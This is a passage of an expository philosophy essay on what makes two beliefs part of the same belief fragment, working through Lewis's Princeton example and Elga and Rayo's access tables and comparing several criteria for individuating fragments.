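# What Makes Two Beliefs Part of the Same Fragment?

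## What a belief fragment is and what counting fragments requires

In the philosophy of mind, a belief fragment is a body of information within one believer that guides some of that person's reasoning and behaviour, but not all of it. Philosophers who accept fragments deny that everything a person believes is available whenever that person thinks or acts. Christopher Cherniak, David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the idea in the 1980s. Borgoni, Kindermann and Onofri, in the 2021 essay collection *The Fragmented Mind*, describe a person's overall belief state as divided into several sub-states that need not be consistent with one another. Aronowitz (2023), reviewing the collection, gives the example of someone who knows in a biology class that sea cucumbers are animals related to starfish, but takes them for a vegetable when they appear on a restaurant menu.

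Egan argued in *Seeing and believing* (2008) that fragmentation isn't always a defect, even in a mind with processing power to spare. Perception and other ways of forming beliefs can go wrong, and a person who has to rely on them may do better to keep some beliefs apart from the rest.

Talking about fragments in the plural suggests that they can be counted, and counting them requires an individuation criterion, which is a rule for when two pieces of information belong to the same fragment. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, observes that most writers on fragmentation say little about what a fragment is, beyond giving a few examples and requiring each fragment to be consistent. One of those examples appears in almost all writing on the subject.

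### Lewis in Princeton

Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), used himself as the specimen. He had once believed three things about the town of Princeton, New Jersey:

- the railroad ran roughly north–south (call this belief N);
- Nassau Street ran roughly east–west (E);
- the two were roughly parallel (P).

By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. If the tracks lie within 20 degrees of north–south and the street within 20 degrees of east–west, they are at least 50 degrees apart and can't be roughly parallel. So the three can't all be true, though any two of them can.

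Lewis reported these beliefs but said almost nothing about how he acted on them. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), added examples of how he might act. Suppose that when someone asks Lewis which way is north, he points at a right angle to the street if he is on Nassau Street, and along the track if he is on the train. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the tracks run parallel, and he gets from one to the other by walking at right angles to both.

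If this man's beliefs about Princeton form one consistent body, he can't hold all three, and whichever one we drop leaves some of his behaviour unexplained. Without N, for example, his beliefs no longer explain why he points so confidently on the train. Supposing that he is less than certain doesn't help much either. At most two of the three can be true together, so coherent probabilities for them add up to no more than 2. He therefore can't be more than two-thirds confident in every one of them, which is less confidence than his pointing shows.

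According to Egan, even while sitting in his office, Lewis is disposed to point one way if asked on the street and another way if asked on the train. These dispositions exist side by side, so Lewis isn't just changing his mind whenever he boards the train. Boarding a train would also give him little reason to revise his view of a street.

The other option is to keep one body of belief and let it be inconsistent. But in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, and Lewis insisted that not everything was true according to his beliefs. One could weaken the logic, as the philosophers Lewis was arguing against proposed. Egan's objection seems stronger than this logical one because it concerns behaviour, and so applies whatever logic one adopts. It is hard to say how a person who always thought Princeton had an impossible layout would act. Maybe he would give up, choose directions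 at random, or start reading about strange geometries. Lewis does none of this. He shows two patterns of behaviour, each sensible if Princeton is laid out a certain way, and the two layouts conflict.

Lewis answered that his beliefs fell into "(overlapping) fragments", which came into action in different situations and never all at once. N belonged to one fragment, E to another, and P to both. Something was true according to his beliefs if and only if it was true according to at least one fragment. He was inclined to think that classical logic holds without restriction within a fragment, so that a fragment contains whatever follows from its contents. But what follows from premises in different fragments may not belong to any fragment. He could therefore believe N, E and P separately without believing their conjunction.

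Stalnaker had much the same structure in his 1984 book *Inquiry*. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) quotes his view that to believe something at a time is to be in at least one belief state at that time that entails it. A person can be in several such states at once, and their dispositions can arise from more than one of them.

Egan puts the point in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might be. A traditional model represents what someone believes by a single set of worlds, the ones that person has not ruled out. Egan represents Lewis's beliefs by two sets. The street and tracks both run north–south in every world of the first set, and both run east–west in every world of the second. Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer, and the philosopher Seth Yalcin has proposed replacing the map with an atlas, from which a person picks a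 page to suit the occasion. Lewis's atlas has two pages, each of which is consistent and shows the street and tracks as parallel.

The pages alone don't determine what Lewis will do. Egan imagines a counterpart of Lewis who uses the north–south page on the street and the east–west page on the train. The two men have the same pages but behave differently, so a full description must also include which page each man uses in which situation. Elga and Rayo do this with access tables, which list the information available in each type of choice situation.

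### The same three beliefs, carved differently

Norby, in *Against fragmentation* (2014), retells the story with a man called Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west, and that the two are parallel. These beliefs have the same form as Lewis's, but Norby groups them differently, putting the two beliefs about direction in one fragment and the belief that the streets are parallel in another.

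Lewis instead puts the two directions in different fragments and the parallel belief in both, and Egan follows him. Norby presents Magellan as a modified version of Lewis's example, not as a reading of Lewis. Still, the change is larger than it looks, because the two ways of dividing the beliefs predict different behaviour. When Magellan uses his beliefs about direction, he gives directions suited to streets that meet at a right angle, which Lewis never does. On the train, Lewis has a map on which Nassau Street runs north–south, which isn't on his list but follows from N and P together (setting the 20 degrees aside).

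In a third version of the example, from Elga and Rayo, Andy treats Charing Cross Road in London as running east–west when he walks and north–south when he takes the train, but he is always confident that there is only one such road. As in Lewis's version, the beliefs about the two directions are in separate fragments, but here the fragments share a belief about how many roads there are.

So a list of what someone believes doesn't settle how the beliefs group, even when everyone agrees that they can't all sit together. The options for Lewis's three beliefs are easy to count. Each fragment has to be consistent, so it can hold at most two of the three. If every belief has a place somewhere and no fragment lies wholly inside another, there are exactly eight arrangements:

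| Which pairs share a fragment | Number of arrangements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None: each belief is alone | 1 | – |
| One pair, with the third belief alone | 3 | Norby's Magellan |
| Two pairs, with one belief in both | 3 | Lewis and Egan |
| All three pairs | 1 | – |

All eight arrangements avoid the contradiction, so consistency, which was the reason for bringing in fragments, does not determine which one is correct. Something else has to, presumably facts about behaviour or about how the mind stores what it knows.

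### Partitions, covers and copies

In mathematics, a partition of a collection puts every item into exactly one group. A cover puts every item into at least one group, so groups may overlap. In the table, Norby's arrangement of the three beliefs is a partition, while Lewis's is only a cover.

Every equivalence relation sorts its items into a partition, and every partition comes from an equivalence relation. A relation is an equivalence relation if it is reflexive (everything bears it to itself), symmetric (if *a* bears it to *b*, then *b* bears it to *a*) and transitive (if *a* bears it to *b* and *b* bears it to *c*, then *a* bears it to *c*). For example, "was born in the same year as" is an equivalence relation that sorts people by birth year, with each person in exactly one group.

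The relation "shares a fragment with" is reflexive and symmetric on any view, but in Lewis's case it isn't transitive. N shares a fragment with P, and P shares a fragment with E, but N and E share none. Similarly, a child who spends half the week with each of two separated parents shares a household with both, though the parents don't share one with each other. Fragments in a case like Lewis's overlap as these households do, so they don't sort beliefs into separate groups the way birth years sort people.

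Overlap is unavoidable if fragments are closed under logic, as Lewis supposed. If A is a belief in one fragment and B a belief in another, the weaker claim "A or B" follows from each, so it belongs to both fragments. Any two closed fragments therefore share members, and dividing beliefs into two or more closed fragments never produces a partition. This is true of Magellan's beliefs too, once we count what follows from the three of them. Johnston gives a more practical reason to expect overlap. People need basic beliefs about space and physical objects more or less all the time, whatever else they are thinking about.

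The first of two possible responses is to accept that fragments form a cover and stop expecting "same fragment" to behave like "same birth year". This is Lewis's response, and it is coherent. But it means that facts about pairs of beliefs no longer determine the fragments. Suppose someone can bring any two of N, E and P to bear together, but never all three, as in the last row of the table. Every pair shares a fragment, just as it would if all three beliefs were in a single one. This person has three fragments, but a complete list of which pairs go together would be the same for someone who has one.

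The second response is to count stored copies of beliefs instead of their contents. When the word "the" occurs many times on a page, philosophers say there is one type and many tokens. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), make the same distinction for beliefs. On their view, a mind can hold several tokens of a single belief in different fragments and process each independently. Lewis would then have had four stored beliefs, not three, with N and one copy of P in one fragment and E and another copy of P in a second. Each stored belief would belong to exactly one fragment, so the fragments would form a partition. Being in the same fragment would also be transitive again, because no single stored belief would share a fragment with both N and E.

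Whether copies are an improvement depends on what beliefs are. If beliefs are items in storage, the number of copies is a fact about the person, and it has consequences. Lewis might learn on the train that the street and the tracks are not parallel, correct one copy, and still act on the other when he is back on Nassau Street. But if fragments are modeled as sets of worlds, the same episode can be described without copies: the news changed one set and left the other as it was. On that model, "P is in both fragments" means only that P is true in every world in both sets. We could still distinguish P-in-the-first-set from P-in-the-second, but this identifies the copies by their fragments, so it can't explain what makes two beliefs part of the same fragment. Copies restore the partition without circularity only if something other than the fragments distinguishes them.

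### Sharing, number and persistence

Writers on fragments often fail to distinguish three questions that can have separate answers: when two beliefs share a fragment, how many fragments a person has, and when a fragment at one time is the same fragment as one at a later time.

The imagined person with three overlapping pairs shows that all the facts about sharing between pairs can still leave the number of fragments open. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact about the number at all. Aronowitz sorts the contributors to *The Fragmented Mind* into two camps. Dispositionalists hold that to have fragments is just to be disposed to a pattern of action best explained by more than one set of beliefs. Representationalists hold that fragments are psychologically real, so how many a person has is not up to the theorist. Elga and Rayo leave room for two attitudes on the dispositionalist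 side. One can hold that a single description of the person's information is correct, or one can treat each description as a model and judge it by how fruitful it is. On the second attitude, asking how many fragments Lewis had is a bit like asking how many regions a country has before anyone has said what the map is for.

Counting fragments is hard even for a realist about storage. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who are representationalists, see no important difference between two stores that a person can access only one at a time and a single store that a person can access only half of at a time. They admit they have no idea what evidence would distinguish poor organisation of information from a poor search through it.

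Persistence raises a separate problem, which the end of Lewis's story illustrates. Once the fragmentation had "healed", Lewis came to think that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast–southwest. With a tolerance of 20 degrees, this rules out both N and E, so he gave up both beliefs about direction and kept P. Knowing which beliefs went together beforehand doesn't settle whether the train map survived with a correction, the street map did, or a new map replaced both. Similarly, knowing who lives together tonight doesn't settle whether they will be the same household after the eldest moves out.

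Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that a person opens a new fragment on entering a new environment, and that when two fragments with conflicting information are active at the same time, they merge into a new, consistent one. They call the merging principle speculative. Aronowitz points out that dispositionalists can ascribe fragments only to stretches of behaviour, and that a fragment may have no clear beginning. But dispositionalists still have to account for change over time. Egan notes that if all new evidence reached every fragment, the fragments would grow more and more alike, and it would be a mystery how anyone became fragmented. Explaining this requires following particular fragments through time and recording which kinds of evidence each is open to.

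Most of what follows is about what makes two beliefs part of the same fragment, because it is hard to count fragments or trace them through time without some idea of what unites the beliefs in each one.

Johnston, borrowing terms from Kindermann and Onofri, calls a division among beliefs of the same kind horizontal and a division between kinds of belief-like state vertical. Only horizontal division is at issue here. In the best-known proposal of a vertical division, Tamar Gendler argues that besides beliefs, people have more automatic states, which she calls aliefs. In her example, a traveller who has left her wallet at home borrows money from a friend, then reaches for the wallet to put the money in. The two kinds of division are independent. A person might use beliefs and aliefs in one train of thought, and Lewis's two beliefs about direction were ordinary beliefs of one kind in different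 fragments. A difference in code doesn't by itself make a division vertical, since someone can hold one belief as a mental map and another as a sentence.

### What to ask of a criterion

A criterion for sharing a fragment should meet three demands.

A criterion for when two beliefs share a fragment should give a determinate answer for any believer and any two of their beliefs, without relying on an unspecified quantity. Those who regard fragments as modelling tools may think this asks too much, and they could be right. Still, it is better to find out where a criterion gives no answer than to assume that it always gives one.

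The answer should also be principled. Grouping a person's beliefs by the day of the week on which the person acquired them would be determinate, and would even produce a partition, but it would be worthless. Arbitrariness is a more serious worry where a criterion depends on how finely one distinguishes situations. For example, being on the train could count as one situation, or each carriage could count as its own. If a theorist could just as well have drawn the lines elsewhere, and would then have found different fragments, the fragments reflect the theorist's choice at least as much as the believer's mind.

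Finally, sorting beliefs into fragments should explain something. Suppose someone says that Lewis points along the tracks because his train fragment is active, and that for this fragment to be active is for Lewis to be disposed to do things like point along the tracks. This only redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain, which is Norby's complaint about fragments in general. Egan favours fragments but also takes the danger seriously, because a theorist free to switch belief states as often as necessary can fit any behaviour. He calls finding the right constraints an open and urgent problem. The obvious solution is to tie fragments to something in the mind that psychologists can study, but they might then find no fragments. Murez's *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* (2021) presents this as a dilemma in which fragments threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically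 refuted".

Four criteria are worth testing against these demands. The first is shared access conditions, where two beliefs belong to the same fragment when they are available to the believer in the same types of choice situation. The second is joint use in inference, which groups beliefs that can all serve as premises in one episode of reasoning. This idea is already present in Lewis's remark that we avoid trouble by not reasoning from mixtures of fragments. The third groups beliefs that the mind holds in the same kind of code or the same store. The fourth is behavioural co-activation, which groups beliefs that tend to be active at the same times over many occasions.

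## Shared access conditions

To apply the criterion of shared access conditions, we need a record of what information is available to a believer and when. Elga and Rayo's access tables are the obvious source.

Elga and Rayo introduce the idea of accessible information with a telephone directory. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which listed the same entries as an ordinary phone book but sorted them by number. Both books contain the answer to "Who has this number?", but only the reverse book lets a reader find it without going through hundreds of pages. Elga and Rayo call information "accessible" when it is immediately available in this way, and they count false information as information too.

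### Jack's neighbour and a missing word

Memory can work like either phone book. Jack seldom sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she's the person in 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he tries but can't recall it. He could redirect a letter addressed to her, though he couldn't greet her by name through her door.

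An access table has a row for each elicitation condition, which is a type of choice situation, and each row pairs the condition with the information available in it. Here are two rows of Jack's table:

| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives a name and asks for the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Someone gives an apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

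A full table would cover every type of choice Jack might face. Combined with his desires, it predicts what he will do in each condition if he acts rationally, which is whatever best serves those desires given the information on that row. The table doesn't specify how Jack stores the information, or whether he stores it explicitly at all before the question comes. Elga and Rayo borrow Parikh's comparison to people who order a book and care only that it ships quickly, not whether the seller had a copy in the warehouse or printed one that morning.

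Elga and Rayo's other main example is the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "MT". Someone can be stuck on this while knowing that "dreamt" is a word and how to spell it. On hearing the answer, they might reasonably think, "I knew that already." According to Elga and Rayo, solving the puzzle changes the solver's table by making old information available for a new purpose, without changing the solver's stock of information about English.

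In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo replace the lists in the right-hand column with probability functions. An agent in condition *c* should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to P*c*, the function on row *c*. They give two rows for a person struggling with a crossword entry that ends in MT. The claim about the spelling of "dreamt" gets a high probability on the row where the word is salient and a low one on the row where it isn't.

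"Salient" means that the person has the word at the forefront of her mind. Describing a condition this way is slightly worrying, because someone who has "dreamt" in mind while looking for a word ending in MT has more or less solved the puzzle. An external description, such as "a friend has just asked whether 'dreamt' ends in MT", avoids this problem because we can check whether it holds without first checking what has come to the person's mind.

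### Can a description of Jack leave out the conditions?

Elga and Rayo argue that it can't. They call relativity to conditions "indexing" and defend it by imagining two exams. The first gives Beatrice Ogden's name and leaves a blank for her apartment number. The second gives the number and leaves a blank for her name.

Jack would pass the first exam and fail the second. Suppose we describe his mind only by listing his beliefs, and that anyone who believes a claim can fill in a blank left in it. Then Jack should pass both exams if he believes that the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden, and fail both if he doesn't.

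One repair is to say that Jack believes the claim relative to the first exam but not the second, which is indexing. Another is to say that his belief is short-lived, acquired only when the first exam prompts him. But then something has to explain why the answer came to him so easily. If nothing in his earlier state of mind explains it, his memories were not part of that state, which is hard to accept. If a stored memory explains it, a description of his mind has to include which prompts lead him to recall it, and these are access conditions again. Access conditions also remain in the description if they are built into what Jack believes, for instance by crediting him with a belief about the answer to one particular blank.

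The argument seems right, but it places very little constraint on the conditions. Any list that separates the two exams will do for Jack.

Not every limit on access divides a mind into fragments. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article published in January 2026, illustrates this with a machine of Stalnaker's that receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first number is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Component C compares the two results and controls the machine's output, which indicates only whether the sum is odd or even. The machine therefore can't make its output depend on whether the first number is even, although A registers this. The machine has this limit in every condition, so the information would be missing from every row of its access table, whereas fragments require a difference between rows.

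### Three criteria from one table

Write A(*x*) for the access profile of a piece of information *x*, which is the set of conditions in which *x* is available. "Available in the same conditions" can then mean at least three things:

- *x* and *y* share a fragment if A(*x*) = A(*y*), so that they are available in exactly the same conditions.
- *x* and *y* share a fragment if A(*x*) and A(*y*) overlap, so that both are available in at least one condition.
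- Each row is a fragment, made up of everything available on it.

Only identical profiles give a partition, because "has the same profile as" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, while "has a profile that overlaps with" isn't transitive. If every belief is available somewhere, rows give a cover rather than a partition, since one belief can appear on many rows. Two profiles overlap exactly when some row contains both beliefs, so overlap and rows group the same pairs. But a list of rows also determines how many groups there are. Overlap doesn't, because it only relates beliefs in pairs, as the last section's example of three overlapping pairs showed.

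Lewis's beliefs about Princeton are a good test with just two conditions, being on the train and being on Nassau Street. N (the tracks run north–south) is available only on the train, E (the street runs east–west) only on the street, and P (the two are parallel) in both. All three profiles differ, so if fragments are groups of beliefs with identical profiles, each belief is alone in its own fragment. This is one of the eight possible arrangements, but not the one Lewis described. It also separates N from P, although Lewis draws on both when he is on the train. One fragment per row (condition) gives Lewis's own arrangement, with N and P in one fragment and E and P in the other.

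Requiring identical profiles can also put a belief and one of its most trivial consequences in different fragments. If *x* entails *y* and every row is closed under entailment, then any row that contains *x* also contains *y*, so A(*x*) is included in A(*y*). Often A(*y*) is larger. When someone asks Jack who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with the name, but presumably he can still use the information that somebody lives there. "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" and "somebody lives in 23-H" therefore have different profiles.

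Overlapping profiles have the opposite weakness. A person's belief that solid objects don't pass through each other is available nearly all the time, so it shares a fragment with nearly all their other beliefs. This is harmless if sharing a fragment is only a relation between pairs of beliefs. But if a theorist tries to form separate groups by chaining overlapping pairs together, one such belief is enough to put nearly all the others in a single group.

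Even so, grouping items by profile is useful. Items with the same profile appear on all the same rows, so every row consists of whole profile groups. With *n* conditions there are at most *n* different rows but up to 2ⁿ − 1 different profiles, excluding information that is available under no condition. Ten conditions therefore allow at most ten fragments on the row criterion but up to 1,023 on the profile criterion.

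All three criteria assume that each item either is or isn't available in a given condition. If the rows give probabilities instead, a cut-off is needed to decide which items count as available. Suppose an item must have a probability of at least 0.9, and a row gives two independent claims a probability of 0.94 each. Both claims are available on that row, but their conjunction isn't, because its probability is only about 0.88. With a cut-off of 0.85, the conjunction would be available too.

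Elga and Rayo reject the idea that a person is confident of whatever some row makes highly probable. The struggling crossword solver's row gives a low probability to the claim that "dreamt" is a word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T, and so a high probability to its negation, which she surely doesn't believe. Requiring high probability on every row would be no better, because then she wouldn't be confident about the spelling of a word she knows. They propose instead that we ascribe beliefs to a person when those beliefs would predict dispositions similar enough to the ones her whole table predicts. That sounds sensible as an account of belief, but anyone who wants to sort beliefs by access then needs one standard for which beliefs the person has and another for when each is available, and neither standard has a numerical threshold.

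### One believer described three ways

A bigger difficulty is that all three criteria depend on how the theorist divides the conditions. In an invented case, a woman remembers three facts, *p*, *q* and *r*, about the house she grew up in. People sometimes ask her questions about the house and sometimes ask her to draw it, and either can happen at work or at home.

| Condition | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
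| Question at work | available | available | – |
| Question at home | available | available | available |
| Drawing at work | – | – | available |
| Drawing at home | – | – | available |

The four rows hold three distinct bodies of information: *p* and *q*; all three facts; and *r* alone, which appears twice.

Suppose a theorist groups conditions by task, question or drawing, and counts a fact as available for a task only if it is available for that task in both places. Then *p* and *q* are available for the question and *r* is available for the drawing, so she finds two fragments. Another theorist groups conditions by place, and counts a fact as available in a place if either task brings it out there. All three facts are then available both at work and at home, so he finds one fragment.

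Both theorists could know everything in the table of four conditions. They would still disagree about whether *p* and *r* share a fragment:

| Conditions used | Groups with identical profiles | Distinct bodies on the rows | Do *p* and *r* share a row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | {*p*, *q*}, {*r*} | {*p*, *q*}, {*p*, *q*, *r*}, {*r*} | Yes |
| By task, available in both places | {*p*, *q*}, {*r*} | {*p*, *q*}, {*r*} | No |
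| By place, available for either task | {*p*, *q*, *r*} | {*p*, *q*, *r*} | Yes |

The result is odder still if we group beliefs by place and require them to be available for both tasks. No belief then counts as available at work, and only *r* counts as available at home. *p* and *q* appear nowhere in the table, even though the woman can answer questions about them anywhere.

The identical-profile criterion does a little better here than the other two, because it keeps *p* and *q* together in every row of the comparison. If two items are alike in every fine condition, they are also alike in any coarser condition whose availability depends only on the fine ones. So merging conditions can join profile groups but never split them, and dividing conditions can only do the reverse. The overlap criterion is less predictable for *p* and *r*. It puts them together when there are four conditions, separates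 them when the theorist groups conditions by task, and puts them together again when she groups by place.

This orderliness doesn't help much in choosing how finely to divide the conditions. With only one condition, "any choice at all", all available beliefs fall into one group. If each cue counts as a separate condition, probably every belief is in a group of its own, because hardly any two will have exactly the same profile. Norby points out that the letters "Sal" might bring back the name of Oregon's capital to someone who couldn't otherwise recall it, and that one memory generally responds to a different set of cues from another, even when both belong to the same memory system.

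### Balancing coverage against system

The grain problem is how finely to individuate elicitation conditions. Elga and Rayo raise it themselves, noting that a table with very fine conditions might be no more than a list of overly specific dispositions. This worry is close to Norby's charge that fragments are trivial.

They prefer to keep tables neutral about cognitive architecture, so that creatures with very different brains can have the same information relative to the same condition. They therefore don't require the rows to match divisions in the subject's cognitive architecture, which would have left the problem to psychology. They propose instead that the conditions strike a good balance between being fine enough to account for as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible and coarse enough to make the table a reasonably systematic description of those dispositions.

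Elga and Rayo give no formula for this balance, but there is a natural way to write one. Among the possible tables T, choose the one with the lowest value of

E(T) + λR(T)

where E(T) is the number of dispositions the table gets wrong, R(T) is its number of rows, and λ is a penalty for each row. If λ is 2, for example, an extra row is worth having only if it removes more than two errors.

The woman remembering her house has twelve relevant dispositions, since each of three facts is or isn't available in each of four conditions. The best tables of each size score as follows:

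| Rows in the table | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Question at work; question at home; drawing | 0 | 3λ |
| Question; drawing | 1 | 1 + 2λ |
| One row for everything | 5 | 5 + λ |

A table with all four rows also makes no errors, but any positive penalty makes it worse than the table with three. The best table has three rows if λ is below 1, two if λ is between 1 and 4, and one if λ is above 4. The number of fragments therefore depends on λ, and the idea of a good balance doesn't determine λ.

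Statisticians face a similar choice when they decide how complicated a curve to fit to data. They can justify a particular penalty for complexity by stating an aim, such as predicting new observations, and making assumptions about where the data came from. The same approach might work for access tables. A theorist who has watched the woman for a week should be wary of rows that rest on one or two observations, because they may reflect accidents. But this reason for a penalty weakens as the theorist gathers more observations, and it would be strange if the number of fragments in the woman's mind depended on how much the theorist knows.

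Another approach is to write out each table with a list of its exceptions and prefer the table that makes the whole text shortest. This replaces the free choice of λ with a rule, but the length of the text depends on the vocabulary of the language it is written in. For example, grouping by task gives a shorter text in a language with a short word for "drawing" and only a long phrase for "at home" than in a language where "drawing" needs the long phrase and "at home" has the short word.

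Fixing λ wouldn't be enough to determine which beliefs share a fragment. Suppose λ is 2, so the best tables have one row for questions and one for drawing. If the question row lists only *p* and *q*, the table is wrong about *r* when someone asks at home. If the row lists all three facts, the table is wrong about *r* when someone asks at work. Each table makes one error, so they tie, but *r* shares a fragment with *p* and *q* only in the second.

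We could break the tie by giving more weight to the conditions the woman meets more often. Then taking a job where people ask about her childhood might change which beliefs share a fragment, even if what she can recall in each condition stays the same. We could also divide "at work" into mornings and afternoons. Errors at work would then count twice, which would break the tie in favor of the first table. So the error count already depends on a choice of grain, which the formula was supposed to settle.

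Matching the subject's dispositions rules out very little, because a theorist who can switch belief states freely can fit any behaviour. Most of the constraint must therefore come from the second requirement. Egan adds in his 2021 *Comments on Elga and Rayo* that if the subject's values can vary from row to row, as Elga and Rayo allow, there are even more ways to fit the same behaviour.

Another objection also pushes towards finer conditions. Suppose it's obvious to someone that one formula entails a second and that the second entails a third, but she can't see that the first entails the third. If a single row contains both obvious entailments, its coherent probability function also contains the entailment from the first formula to the third, so the table wrongly predicts that she'll notice it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* takes this objection from earlier critics and uses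 it against Elga and Rayo. They could reply that a row has to contain the logical information only for sentences that are salient in its condition, so each question about a pair of formulas could have its own row. But this makes the conditions very fine, and it looks artificial for tasks that need a lot of information at once. In a passage the article quotes, Soysal argues that a chess player can have all the rules and the positions on the board in one belief state for the single task of winning.

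Elga and Rayo may accept some of this. They leave open whether different theoretical contexts call for different tables of the same person, and whether these could combine into one "super table". A combined table would presumably need conditions at least as fine as those in each original table, so it could again end up as a mere list. How serious the problem is also depends on whether a table should state a fact about the believer or only serve as a useful model. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz would like a realistic model of access that avoids commitments about cognitive architecture, but he isn't sure there is a good level of description for one. He suspects that some of the data may reflect lower-level facts with no simple, systematic description at the level of belief.

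### Playing well while giving bad advice

Access conditions must record more than the type of situation a person is in. Egan represents a total belief state as a set of pairs. Each pair matches a single fragment, which he calls a belief state, with the sphere of behaviour it guides. We can get such pairs from an access table by grouping all the rows with the same content. In the invented example, the state containing only *r* is paired with drawing, wherever the drawing happens. Egan lists questions, tasks, features of environments, circumstances, physical locations and incoming stimuli as things that might define a sphere.

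An example that Egan adapts from Stalnaker narrows the options. Ron is an expert chess player, and the best explanation of his play is that he has a rich set of sound beliefs about strategy. But he is terrible at putting strategy into words. Sometimes he plays excellent chess while giving sincere but awful advice to classmates at other boards. One belief state explains his moves and another explains his advice, and both guide him at the same time.

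If conditions were only circumstances, Ron would have one row for sitting in the common room. The table would predict good advice if that row contained sound strategy, and bad moves if it contained bad strategy. Dividing the circumstances more finely by time or place wouldn't help, because he moves and advises at the same minute in the same chair. The table has to separate playing from advising.

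In *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a system has access to information *i* in condition *c* for the purpose of producing behaviour *b* if and only if it is disposed to make *b* depend on *i* in *c*. An access profile then becomes a set of condition-behaviour pairs. Elga and Rayo's tables already allow for such pairs. They treat elicitation conditions as purposes when that is convenient, and they use separate rows for different tasks, as with a witness who picks a face from a lineup and then helps to draw it, or a patient who can post a card through a slot but can't match the slot's angle in any other way.

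Ron's case also shows that, on the overlap criterion, "available together" has to mean available for the same task. His good and bad ideas about strategy are available at the same time and in the same room, but for different tasks. If being available at the same time were enough, they would share a fragment, and that fragment would contain the contradiction that fragments were supposed to remove.

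Adding tasks to the conditions raises its own grain problem. Under Elga and Rayo's rule, an agent in a choice condition should maximise expected utility using the probability function on that row, but Ron is in two conditions at once. If we treat "advance the knight and tell Sam to bring out his queen" as a single option, neither row is the right one for judging it. We have to divide what Ron is doing into two choices before we can look up a probability function for either. This is easy when he moves a piece on his own board and gives advice about another, but much harder when he explains his own move while making it, since he may be doing one thing or two.

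A more disciplined way to choose conditions is to use questions. Elga and Rayo cite Yalcin's proposal that a person believes things relative to questions, where a question is a partition of the possible worlds by its answer in each. Questions can then be compared exactly, since one is at least as fine as another if every answer to the first settles the second. Egan's character Lucille can't say what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* was called, but she agrees at once when someone asks whether it was Gretl. She can answer only the yes-or-no question, which is coarser than the open one.

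But ordering questions from coarse to fine doesn't tell us which of them should have rows. Ron may also be a difficulty, because the same position could come up on two boards, and he might answer "What is the best move here?" correctly when he plays but wrongly when he speaks. Egan does think Yalcin's approach can respond to cases like Ron's. It could treat what to play and what to recommend as different questions, but then the conditions again depend on how we divide tasks.

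Even with the conditions fixed, two beliefs on the same row may not be usable together. Someone asked to name a country in Africa may be able to give any of fifty answers, and so have fifty pieces of information immediately available, without being able to bring all fifty into one train of thought. Elga and Rayo avoid this problem by putting a single coherent probability function on each row, which in effect assumes that whatever is certain on a row is also combined there. Whether a person can combine two available beliefs is a further fact about that person, and if the criterion is joint use in inference, that fact determines whether the beliefs belong to the same fragment.

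## Joint use in inference

A set of beliefs is jointly usable if the person who holds them can use them all as premises in one episode of reasoning. On the criterion of joint use, a fragment is a jointly usable set that would stop being jointly usable if we added any other belief the person holds. Two fragments can differ in size.

If a set of beliefs is jointly usable, so is every subset, because a reasoner can always leave a premise out. A complete list of fragments therefore determines which sets are jointly usable, since these are the sets contained in some fragment. Every belief belongs to at least one fragment, and some usually belong to more than one, because a belief may be usable with each of two others that aren't usable with each other.

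*Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang 2023) gives a simple example of separation. Someone knows that it's raining and that AC Milan's game will be canceled if it rains. If these two pieces of knowledge are in different fragments, the person might never work out that the game will be canceled.

The definition doesn't specify how much prompting "can" allows. In *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, Lai (2025) describes reading at lunch that severe weather has canceled afternoon classes, then walking to the gym and finding that the weather has closed it too. He slaps his forehead, because in some sense he knew this. At lunch, a friend's question about the gym's opening hours would have been enough to make him combine the two relevant beliefs. If "can" allows any amount of prompting, nearly all of a person's beliefs are jointly usable, but if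 it allows none, every lapse of attention marks a boundary between fragments. Deciding how much prompting to allow therefore raises the same grain problem as access tables.

"Can" might also mean "may". Johnston points out that those who confine reasoning to one fragment at a time disagree about what kind of limit this is. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that a person can't be aware of two contradictory beliefs together. The logicians Schotch and Jennings allow people to be aware of both, but let only consistent sets serve as premises in a single proof. Lewis thought that one shouldn't reason from a mixture of fragments. "Can" has to mean ability if it is to individuate fragments. People often combine beliefs they ought to keep apart, and a rule against combining them doesn't show that anything in the mind separates them.

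### From pairs to larger sets

Lewis wrote that his whole system of beliefs "never manifested itself all at once". This means only that he couldn't use one very large set of beliefs together, which would be true even if he could use every smaller set. His three beliefs about Princeton are consistent in pairs but inconsistent together, which shows how little we learn from small sets about larger ones.

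The same thing can happen with groups of any size. Suppose we have *n* unrelated claims and add the claim that at least one of them is false. Any *n* of these *n* + 1 claims can be true together, but all *n* + 1 can't. So if consistency limits which beliefs a person can use together, we can't build fragments from a relation between any fixed number of beliefs.

Davidson starts from pairs of beliefs when he draws boundaries between parts of the mind. In an example of his that Johnston retells, Carlos is about to take a driving test. He has failed twice, his instructor is discouraging, and he believes he will fail. This belief is painful, and the pain causes him to also believe that he won't fail. Davidson puts a boundary between the two beliefs, and the boundary disappears if Carlos becomes aware of both. It is a theorist's aid to understanding Carlos, and Carlos shouldn't expect to find it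 by introspection.

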